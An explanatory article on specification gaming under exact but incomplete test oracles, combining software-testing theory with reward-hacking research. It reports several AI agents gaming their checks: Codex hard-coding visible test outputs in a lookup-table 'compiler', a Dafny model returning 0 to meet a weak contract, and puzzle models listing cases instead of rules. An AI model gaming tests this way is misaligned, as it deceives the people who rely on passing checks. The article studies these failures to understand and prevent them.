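# Specification gaming with exact objectives and incomplete test oracles

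## Exact rewards, learned rewards and test oracles

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behavior that scores well on a stated objective without doing what the people who set the objective wanted. The objective can be a points total in a computer game, a formula for how well a robot has stacked two blocks, or a set of tests that software has to pass. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues reported having collected around 60 examples from AI research.

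In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents (language models that write, run and revise code with little supervision) to build a C compiler, which translates C source code into machine instructions. The agents could see one set of tests, while a second set stayed hidden. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then computed a short fingerprint of each input program, looked it up in the table, and emitted code that wrote out the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent favored higher scores on the visible tests, so it selected the lookup table.

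That scoring was exact. Ordinary tests ran as written, and an incorrect program still passed nearly all of them, because they covered only a small sample of the C programs a compiler has to handle. Specification gaming therefore doesn't require an imprecise reward learned from human judgments, although one common view attributes it to such rewards.

Researchers define gaming differently. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) defines it by purpose. It uses a language model to label code edits, with instructions to count an edit as a hack if its purpose is to pass the tests by some means other than a correct general implementation, such as recognizing particular test inputs and returning hard-coded answers. An ordinary implementation does not count, even if it is wrong. Zhao and colleagues use an outcome measure, the reward hacking gap,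 which is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. On their SQL database task, agents often wrote a separate handler for each kind of query clause. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combine clauses in a single query. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate, and under the labeling instructions it would probably count as an honest mistake. The outcome definition suits a study of checks better, because a check that passes a wrong program has failed regardless of how the program came to be wrong. However, it combines honest errors and deliberate exploits in one figure, so rates under the two definitions are not comparable.

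### How a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning a model produces an output, some procedure assigns the output a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe the version that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model samples a group of G responses to the same prompt. A checker gives each response a reward r of 0 or 1. The algorithm then compares each response with its group:

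A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

Here A_i is the "advantage" of response i, std is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

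Suppose a model writes eight programs and two pass the tests, one a real solution and the other a lookup table. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The lookup table gets the same advantage as the real solution because the formula doesn't account for how a program passed. Gupta and Joshi note that the algorithm amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

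In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, and developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict those judgments and use its predictions as the reward. Krakovna and colleagues explain that this is useful because recognizing a good outcome is often easier than specifying what makes it good. The reward model can be wrong because the human judgments were wrong or because it generalizes poorly to outputs unlike those it has seen. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, and the human evaluator mistook this for a grasp.

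Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with a program called a verifier. The name comes from Tülu 3, a recipe for the later stages of language-model training. For a mathematics problem, the verifier extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a reference answer. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small automatic checks that each test one piece of the code. These rewards are cheap and need no human annotators, and many researchers have assumed that they are hard to game.

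However, the term RLVR covers several kinds of verifier. Those that Gupta and Joshi survey include answer checkers, test runners, and language models that judge a response against a reference. A reward from a language-model judge is a learned proxy, even when a paper classifies it as RLVR.

### What software testing means by an oracle

Software testers call the procedure for deciding whether a program behaved correctly a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the subject, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. In 1981, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking test output for correctness, which could be a table, hand-calculated values, a simulation or an informal description of requirements. The tester Michael Bolton, who quotes this passage on the website DevelopSense, objects to the word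 "correctness". He argues that a failed check can reveal a problem, but no number of passed checks can prove that a program works.

Elaine Weyuker had by then questioned whether testers usually have an oracle at all. Some programs are written because nobody knows the answer in advance, so testers have nothing to compare the output with. They can still catch some errors. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by Cem Kaner, gives the example of multiplying 1.465732 by 2.74312. Few people know the product offhand, but anyone can tell that 7,000,000 is wrong. Weyuker called this kind of limited knowledge a partial oracle.

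Barr and colleagues turned these ideas into definitions. A test consists of stimuli and observed responses, and they take both words broadly. Stimuli include configuration settings and database contents as well as typed inputs, and responses include running time and power consumption as well as printed outputs. Write a for a sequence of such activity. Then:

- A test oracle D is a partial function from test activity to true or false. "Partial" is the mathematician's word: D may have no verdict on some activity.
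- The ground truth G is a total oracle, with a verdict on everything, and the verdict is always right.
- D is sound if D(a) implies G(a). Whatever D accepts really is correct.
- D is complete if G(a) implies D(a). Whatever is correct, D accepts.

They also define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. The ground truth G is a theoretical tool, since nobody can consult it outside the most trivial cases. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the assumption of a single ground truth unreasonable, because engineers may differ on what counts as correct behavior. When people use a verifier to train a model, G stands for the behavior that the people who set the task intended. If they disagree, whether the verifier is sound depends on whose intention G represents.

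Under the definitions above, an oracle can be complete and still accept wrong outputs. Suppose a function should sort a list in ascending order, and the oracle checks only whether the output is in ascending order. A function that returns the empty list for every input passes. The oracle is complete because it accepts every correctly sorted list, and unsound because it also accepts a wrong one, though most people would call the check incomplete because it misses things. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) define the two words the same way in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*. In criticizing an earlier formal framework, they note that it required only that an oracle accept correct programs, so an oracle that returns "true" for everything meets the requirement.

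A check can also miss errors because it gives no verdict on some inputs. If the only test of the sorting function is that [3, 1, 2] must become [1, 2, 3], the oracle is undefined on every other list. This is harmless as long as people remember it. But training needs a single number for the whole program, and the usual rule is to give a reward of 1 if all the tests pass. This rule in effect counts missing verdicts as passes, so an oracle that was only undefined on most inputs becomes unsound as a check on whole programs.

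"False positive" is also ambiguous. *GAssert* (2021), which presents a tool for improving the assertions that programmers embed in code, uses it for a correct program state in which the assertion fails. Gupta and Joshi use it for an incorrect response that earns a reward. These meanings are opposites, and each is normal in its own field.

A *false accept* is a wrong behavior that the oracle passes, and a *false reject* is a correct behavior that it fails. A *partial oracle* checks only some inputs or only some properties of the intended behavior. Both the single test on [3, 1, 2] and the check for ascending order are partial oracles. Oracles that check only some properties are common because, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, a necessary condition for a right answer is often easy to write down when correctness as a whole is not. Such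 a check can reliably reject some bad answers but cannot certify a good one.

Testing practice has tended to tolerate false accepts. Staats and colleagues observe that most oracles aim to accept everything correct and that few are sound, often because they check only some of a program's outputs. *GAssert* presents a tool that requires zero false rejects before it reduces false accepts, which it does by 40% on average compared with the initial assertions. *GAssert* gives false rejects priority because a false alarm sets off a time-consuming debugging session. This is sensible for a human tester, but training also has to account for what each error teaches the model. The Qwen Team (2026), drawing on its experience of training Alibaba's Qwen models, points out in *The Verification Horizon* that a false reject penalizes correct behavior and a false accept reinforces incorrect behavior. A reward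 built from an existing test suite may therefore reinforce incorrect behavior because the suite tolerates false accepts.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle gets its information:

- A specified oracle judges behavior against a formal specification, which may be as modest as an assertion (317 publications).
- A derived oracle takes its information from some other artifact, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program, a second implementation written independently, or a relation that must hold between several runs (245).
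- An implicit oracle relies on general knowledge of what is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash (76).
- A human oracle is a person who inspects the behavior because no automatic check exists; research here tries to reduce the work involved (56).

Many verifiers in RLVR are derived oracles. For example, the Qwen Team makes coding tasks by taking existing changes to public software projects and separating each into the fix and the tests that came with it. The resulting verifier must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. This shows only that it can tell those two versions apart, and the team uses an additional model-based judge to assess whether it also matches what the task description asks for.

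### Exactness and coverage

A reward's exactness is easy to confuse with its coverage. A reward is exact if a fixed program computes it, with no learned part and no randomness, so the same output always earns the same score. Coverage is how much of the intended behavior the reward takes into account.

Exact rewards with full coverage exist in small worlds. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar V, 2026) covers authorization policies, which are sets of rules that decide whether to allow a request. Only 124,416 contexts can arise, so a program can go through all of them and list every minimal sufficient reason for every decision. It can then compute whether the reasons a model cites are the ones that settle the case. Arunkumar V also degrades this verifier in seven ways, which do not all damage the same property. Rewarding only the outcome reduces coverage because the program no longer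 checks the reasons. Noise in extracting the model's reasons, or using a language-model judge instead of the program, removes exactness. With a stale policy, the program is still exact but checks against the wrong rules.

| | Checks all of the intended behavior | Checks part of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact** | The undegraded authorization verifier of Arunkumar V | The visible tests for the C compiler in the study by Zhao and colleagues |
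| **Learned or noisy** | A language-model judge that assesses a program against everything its specification asks for | A reward model fitted to the judgments of people who see a robot hand from one camera angle |

The lower left cell describes what the judge evaluates, but the judge's verdicts can still be wrong, and so can an exact program's. A checker that compares strings will always reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the reference.

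A robot experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe shows that a specification can cover more of the intended task without becoming more or less exact. The designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The designers had left out these conditions, though each is as computable as the original one.

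Full coverage is hard to achieve outside small worlds. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* credits the tester Doug Hoffman with the argument that no oracle can specify everything about the state a program should leave behind. A program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 passes the obvious test, but something is badly wrong if it took ten hours. A tester who adds a time limit still hasn't checked memory, the hard disk or the printer. *The Verification Horizon* describes the resulting trade-off. Unit tests take few resources to run and are fairly robust, but they "cover only a thin layer of intent". Language-model judges reflect more of what people want, but a model can learn to exploit them as it grows stronger in training. Human experts avoid both weaknesses, but nobody can hire enough of them to score a training run.

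The rival explanations of specification gaming differ on the upper right cell of the table, where an exact check covers only part of the task. Such a check should be safe if gaming requires a learned reward, but it can still be gamed if partial coverage is enough.

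## Whether gaming requires a learned reward

In an August 2024 post excerpted by Willison (2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model used to train chatbots "just a vibe check". He described it as a proxy for what looks good to human raters, rather than the actual objective of solving problems correctly. He wrote that developers can't train against it for long because the language model quickly learns to game it.

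Karpathy contrasted this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played against itself and learned from who won. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* describes his thought experiment, in which DeepMind used human feedback instead. People would have compared board positions and picked the ones they preferred. About 100,000 comparisons would have trained a reward model, and AlphaGo would have learned to reach positions that look good to people, though looks can be misleading in Go. Karpathy added that an equivalent of winning is hard to define for many ordinary requests, such as summarizing an article or telling a joke.

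The Chinese developer DeepSeek acted on similar reasoning. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends checking answers by rule wherever possible because this is "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the company's reasoning model, reports that DeepSeek did not use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. It did use reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because it had found that more steps might lead to reward hacking.

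Researchers in 2026 still disagree about whether the checks that replaced reward models measure correctness exactly. Arunkumar V writes that "in mathematics and code the verifier is exact" and that nearly everywhere else it is a proxy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also says that mathematics and code have deterministic ground-truth answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that a program that runs tests "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can", though it also makes the weaker claim that hacking is easier against a learned proxy. But Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, argues that training treats a pass as ground truth even though the test suites in use aren't reliable enough for that. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, report that models game a verifier with no learned part.

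Part of this dispute is verbal, because the following uses of "proxy" and "exact" are compatible. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, treat the verifier's reward as the proxy and correctness as the true objective. In this usage, any objective that does not fully capture the intention is a proxy, whether a neural network or a ten-line program computes it. Arunkumar V calls a verifier exact because it settles whether an outcome is right, and adds that outcome verifiers for mathematics and code cannot provide ground truth about why a model made its decision.

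People may also disagree about what the intention is. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* describes tests at Meta that simulate whole communities of users, where one user's correct oracle may contradict another's. If one person wants a search to find a photograph and the person in it wants it hidden, a program that returns the photograph satisfies only the first. This disagreement matters less in the cases below, where nobody would defend the behavior as what the designers intended.

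Two substantive claims remain:

- Gaming needs a learned proxy, so an exact reward prevents it.
- Gaming follows whenever the oracle is partial, however exact it is.

These two claims could both be false. The comparison with Go is no help in deciding between them because it changes two things at once. A reward model for Go would be learned and would measure something other than winning, whereas the result of the game is exact and is everything the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues cite AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised human experts, as an example of the desirable novelty that optimization can produce when the specification is right.

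### Exact rewards that agents have gamed

Gaming does not require a learned reward. The robot that flipped a Lego block instead of stacking it was rewarded for the height of the block's bottom face, which was computed directly from the block's position without a human or neural network judging the result. Krakovna and colleagues give another example from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish quickly and added points for hitting green blocks along the track, but the boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

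Someone who shares Karpathy's view could reply that these rewards were careless stand-ins. Points for green blocks are reward shaping (small rewards along the way that make a task easier to learn), whereas a verifier for mathematics or code checks the finished result. This is a fair reply to the boat example, and answering it requires a case in which the finished result is checked as rigorously as possible.

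In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which the developer writes a contract stating what a function must guarantee. A verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the contract on every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests only sample the inputs. During training, the average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. The contract for one of those problems, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result be a non-negative integer. The model's program always returned 0, and the verifier correctly proved that it met the contract. Another contract mentioned a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called that function. The program was correct, but the model had not solved the problem Tan meant to set.

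Tan concludes that the reward was "correct relative to the specification" and that the specification was too weak. The inspection covered only five logged problems at each checkpoint, so it shows that gaming occurred but not how much of the 0.581 came from it. One clear case is still enough to refute the claim that exact rewards prevent gaming. A proof over all inputs leaves no input unchecked, but what the contract requires can still differ from what its author wanted.

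The puzzles that Helff and colleagues used have a similar gap. The model is supposed to state a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east", and a program checks whether the rule gives the right direction for each train. Some models just list each train with its direction, which passes the check without stating a general rule.

### Incomplete rewards that are safe to optimize

The claim that gaming follows from any partial oracle needs a precise account of when an incomplete reward does harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, provide one. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, by which an agent chooses its actions. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

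J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

That is, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. The definition does not depend on how the proxy was obtained, so it applies equally to learned and handwritten rewards.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], one point per clean room. One possible proxy, [1, 0, 0], rewards only the attic. Another, [1, 1, 0], rewards the attic and the bedroom. Both leave out something the owner wants. The robot has eight options if it makes no random choices:

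| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy [1, 0, 0] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it scores the attic alone at 1 and the bedroom and kitchen together at 0, while the owner prefers the two rooms by 2 to 1. The proxy [1, 1, 0] shows that an incomplete reward can be unhackable, because it never scores one option above another that the owner prefers. Options that score 2 are worth at least 2 to the owner, those that score 1 are worth 1 or 2, and those that score 0 are worth at most 1.

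A small change in the owner's values could make the proxy hackable, however. If the kitchen were worth 1.5 to the owner, cleaning it alone would be better than cleaning only the attic, but the proxy would rank them in the opposite order. Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rough guide that a designer can omit details if together they matter less than any single detail that the reward includes. A proxy that ignores differences in importance can also be hackable. The proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable if the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], but not if it is [1, 1.5, 3], because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms combined.

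An unhackable proxy doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes the job. Under [1, 1, 0], a robot gets the top score if it cleans the attic and the bedroom but leaves the kitchen dirty. Used as an oracle for "the house is clean", the proxy would falsely accept this result. Skalse and colleagues guarantee only that pursuing the score will never leave the owner worse off.

Even this guarantee fails if the robot can act at random. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], a robot that always cleans only the attic gets a reward of 1, while one that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten gets 0.9 on average. Their true rewards are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

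Skalse and colleagues prove that this is generally the case. Over all stationary stochastic policies, which choose actions at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The result still holds for only those policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic. With a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. Language models sample their outputs, so the first result is more relevant to them, although the proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions.

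This result shows that a harmful pair of policies exists, but leaves open whether training ever moves from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts pairs that hardly matter in practice, such as one that includes neglecting the dishes and solving climate change, a behavior that an agent training to wash dishes is very unlikely to find. In a study they cite, by Pan and colleagues (2022), optimizing hand-written proxy rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

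Partial coverage makes gaming possible almost everywhere, but how often it happens depends on the agent's capability as well as the check. Krakovna and colleagues note that a strong algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss, in which case the weaker one ends up closer to what the designer wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this. If a proxy carries only a modest amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it causes a catastrophe, but if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy with the same amount of information improves on the status quo.

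### When a binary check favors wrong answers

The derivation below illustrates this dependence for an idealized learner, using made-up numbers. It assumes that the check never rejects a correct answer.

Suppose that on one task a language model gives a correct answer with probability p and a wrong answer that the check accepts with probability q. The check rejects everything else. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

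w = q / (p + q).

If p = 0.30 and q = 0.05, then w is about 14%. On a harder task with p = 0.001 and the same q, w is about 98%. Wrong answers make up most of the rewarded answers whenever q exceeds p. A check can therefore be adequate for a task the model often solves and useless for one it almost never solves, even if q is the same for both.

The flipped block fits this description. If the two blocks are equally tall, flipping the red block raises its bottom face to about the same height as stacking it does, and earns about the same reward. But flipping is much easier, so an untrained robot will do it by accident far more often than it stacks the blocks. The same imbalance appears when a training algorithm compares a group of answers to one prompt. On the harder task, a group of 16 answers, the size used to train DeepSeek-R1, has a 56% chance of containing at least one falsely accepted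 answer and a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one.

Training then changes p and q. A common objective rewards accepted answers and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, called the reference. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer y by a factor that depends only on the reward:

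π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Correct and falsely accepted answers both have r = 1, so both p and q grow by the same factor, e^(1/β)/Z, and the ratio q/p stays as it was. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, state the general result: at this optimum training acts as a filter, which increases the probability of the accepted answers as a whole without changing their composition. With β = 0.2, the two tasks come out as follows:

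| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before training | 30% | 0.1% |
| Falsely accepted answers before training | 5% | 5% |
| Correct answers at the optimum | 85% | 1.7% |
| Falsely accepted answers at the optimum | 14% | 87% |
| Wrong share of accepted answers, before and after | 14% | 98% |

Whether the harder task is a case of reward hacking depends on the definition. Correct answers became more common, so by the standard of Skalse and colleagues, the higher reward did not reduce performance on the true objective. But the model now gives a wrong answer that passes the check 87% of the time, up from 5%. The check would have flagged most of the model's failures before training but now flags very few.

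Pooling several tasks can also produce misleading measurements. Across the two tasks, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 25% to 54%, although it does not change on either task. The pooled share rises only because the harder task, which used to contribute few accepted answers, now contributes almost half. Li and colleagues warn that earlier studies report the pooled share, so a rise in it does not by itself show that training has favored wrong answers over correct ones on any task.

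Actual training departs from this optimum. DeepSeek-R1 used a KL coefficient of only 0.001, and Zhang used no KL penalty. The training algorithm also takes a limited number of small steps and may stop well short of the best policy. At least three things can shift the ratio as a result.

One is the plain policy gradient, which adjusts the model in the direction that most increases the average reward. Suppose there is one correct answer and one falsely accepted answer, and the model has a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. Then

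d/dt log(q/p) = (q − p)(1 − p − q).

Training increases the lead of whichever answer is more probable, and the drift fades as the pass rate approaches 1. The right-hand side is about −0.16 on the easier task, so training favors the correct answer, and about +0.05 on the harder task, so training favors the wrong one. The comparison is between individual answers. If the model can phrase a correct answer in 30 equally likely ways, each has a probability of 0.01 on the easier task, and a single wrong answer with probability 0.05 is more probable than any of them.

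Generalization across tasks also matters, because one set of parameters produces the answers to every prompt. If a wrong answer passes on one task and fails on others, the failures reduce its probability on every task, including the one where it passes. Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each problem. Wrong answers initially made up about 13% of accepted answers. This share fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same one, it ended at 16% on average, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. Whether the share rose or fell also depended on the size of the training steps. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared the wrong answer made no difference.

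This suggests that training should favor an exploit that works on every task, such as editing the test file, over one that works on a single task, such as a lookup table for that task's inputs. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about why studies of language models disagree. It is compatible with Zhang's result that the share of wrong programs among rewarded ones did not rise during training on leaky coding tests, where each task has its own errors.

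Finally, accepted answers may not all receive the same reward. The formula for the optimum then multiplies q/p by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the wrong answer's reward minus the correct answer's. A later version of Tan's setup allowed the model up to four attempts and gave a reward of 1 for a program that verified on the first, 0.75 on the second, and so on. This discount is a sensible way to encourage efficiency, but it also favors a shortcut that verifies at once over a real solution that needs one repair. In that case Δ is 0.25, and with β = 0.2 the ratio at the optimum rises by a factor of about 3.5. In the boat race, the reward favored the wrong behavior directly, because circling could score more than finishing.

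Moya and colleagues give the general condition for a rising reward to coincide with falling correctness. Write a for the pass rate p + q. Since p = a(1 − w), correctness falls when

a · dw/dt > (1 − w) · da/dt.

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as more answers pass. At the KL-regularized optimum, w does not depend on how strongly the model has moved toward passing answers, so the left side is zero and correctness cannot fall. Moya and colleagues attribute growth in w to two forces. First, falsely accepted answers contribute to each training update in proportion to their share, so a larger share strengthens the pressure toward them. Second, an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones may favor falsely accepted answers even more, for instance if both kinds of accepted answer have the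 same format. The second force can also lower w, and can outweigh the first.

A developer who sees only the verifier's rewards can measure p + q but not p or q separately. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record, including the model's parameters and every verdict, has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so no monitor that relies on this record alone can tell the two cases apart. Doing so requires further information about correctness, such as audits of some accepted answers.

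### What a learned reward adds

Karpathy and DeepSeek were right that learned rewards have a weakness of their own. As training changes the language model, its outputs become less like those the reward model was trained on, and the scores become less reliable. Some outputs score too low and others too high, and training makes the ones that score too high more likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a language model that repeats rare words or word fragments because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

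Researchers call it over-optimization when the true objective improves at first and then gets worse while the proxy score continues to rise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) published the best-known measurements, which relate performance to the KL distance from the original model. As Arunkumar V notes, they used another learned reward model's scores as the true objective. Both the proxy and the target were therefore learned, and over-optimization arose because they differed. Lambert describes an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of human preferences in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized a language model against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first no longer carried over to the second.

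Lambert calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in reinforcement learning from human feedback because the reward is a learned model. If so, a learned reward is enough to produce gaming, but gaming may also occur without one. Lambert's chapter describes over-optimization as a mismatch with "our checker functions", which include scoring functions as well as reward models.

The formula for the KL-regularized optimum shows how much a learned score can increase gaming. A binary check gives at most 1, so a wrong answer can tie with a correct one but never beat it, whereas a reward model can score a wrong answer higher. If a reward model gives a correct answer 1 and a string of rare words 3, and β is again 0.2, the optimum multiplies the ratio of nonsense to correct answers by e^10, or about 22,000. If the original model gave correct answers 30% of the time and the nonsense once in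 100,000 attempts, the optimum produces about seven nonsense outputs for every ten correct answers. Under a binary check, the nonsense would stay rare relative to correct answers.

The protection comes from giving every accepted answer the same reward, which a fixed program does not always do. The boat's points came from a fixed program and had no ceiling. A developer could also set a pass mark for a reward model's score and give every answer above it the same reward. The reward model would still make errors on unfamiliar outputs, but no wrong answer could earn more than a correct one that also passed.

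Learned judgments can also cover what an exact check leaves out. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) concerns models trained on instructions whose fulfillment a program can check. Earlier researchers in that area found that models exploited the programs, so they added learned preference models or language-model checks of whether the answer did what the user meant. Their aim was to prevent hacking, which was also DeepSeek's reason for removing learned rewards from reasoning tasks. The added checks required running a second model throughout training.

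## Finite test suites and the wrong programs that pass them

A model can game an exact check that covers only part of a task. Test suites almost always cover only part, because they have a finite number of inputs and most programs have to handle an unlimited number. A sorting function, for example, should accept lists of any length. Some wrong programs will therefore pass a suite even if all of its expected outputs are right.

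One such program is easy to write. Suppose the suite has n inputs x_1, …, x_n with expected outputs y_1, …, y_n. The program stores these n pairs. If a new input matches a stored one, the program returns the stored output, and otherwise it returns 0. It passes every test, however large n is, and is wrong on every other input whose correct output isn't 0. Codex's lookup-table "compiler" was a program of this kind.

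A program can also pass every test and still be wrong on one untested input. Any correct program can be turned into one like this by adding a line that returns a wrong output for that input. When there are infinitely many possible inputs, a finite suite always leaves some untested, so a longer suite rules out some wrong programs but leaves infinitely many others.

### Counting the functions that pass

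On a finite domain, one can count the functions that agree with a suite. Let X be the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs, with |X| and |Y| members. A function assigns one output to each input, so there are |Y|^|X| functions in all. Tests on n different inputs fix n of the outputs and leave the rest open, so the number of functions that agree with the suite is

|Y|^(|X| − n).

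A function that takes one byte and answers yes or no has 256 possible inputs. After 100 of them have been tested, 2^156 candidate functions remain, or about 9 × 10^46, and only one is correct. About 750 million are wrong on five inputs or fewer, a tiny share of the total. The average candidate is wrong on 78 of the 156 untested inputs, which is no better than guessing. The 100 results alone therefore provide no information about the other inputs. A tester who expects the program to be right on those inputs too is relying on something else, usually a belief about how its author wrote it.

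Each further test halves the number of candidates, and after 256 tests only the correct function is left. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* that exhaustive testing determines whether a program has defects but is infeasible in practice. It is feasible for a small domain such as Arunkumar V's authorization contexts. But a function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years. Exhaustive testing also requires that the output depend only on the input, and it checks only the properties that the tests observe.

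### When a finite suite can prove correctness

In the 1970s, researchers tried to work out when a finite suite can nevertheless prove a program correct. Goodenough and Gerhart, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem concerns criteria for choosing a suite, such as "run every statement at least once". A criterion needs two properties, which lecture notes by Anderson (2000) define under the names "consistent" and "complete":

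- It is *reliable* for a program if the suites that meet it either all pass or all fail.
- It is *valid* for a program if, whenever the program is wrong, at least one suite that meets it fails.

Suppose a criterion is both reliable and valid, and a program passes one test suite that meets it. Because the criterion is reliable, the program also passes every other suite that meets it. If the program were wrong, it would fail at least one of these suites, because the criterion is valid. The program must therefore be correct.

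A criterion can have either property without the other. If a sorting function wrongly returns its input unchanged, the criterion "use only lists with one element" is reliable, because every such suite passes, but it isn't valid. "Use any lists" is valid, because some suites contain an unsorted list, but it isn't reliable, because a suite of sorted lists still passes. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that testing every statement, or even every path through the program, is usually not enough for reliability. Using their theorem in practice depends on being able to show that a test is reliable.

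William Howden proved in 1976 that no algorithm can produce, for every program, a finite test suite that reveals an error whenever the program is wrong. Such a suite always exists, because one input on which the program fails is enough if it is wrong, and any suite will do if it is correct. But a tester who chose a suite this way would already have to know whether the program is correct.

Training makes the problem harder because a developer who uses a test suite as a reward usually chooses the suite before the model writes any programs, whereas a tester can choose one for an existing program. The developer's suite has to expose every wrong program the model might write. No finite suite can do this when there are infinitely many possible inputs, because a lookup table built from the suite will always pass it and can still be wrong on other inputs.

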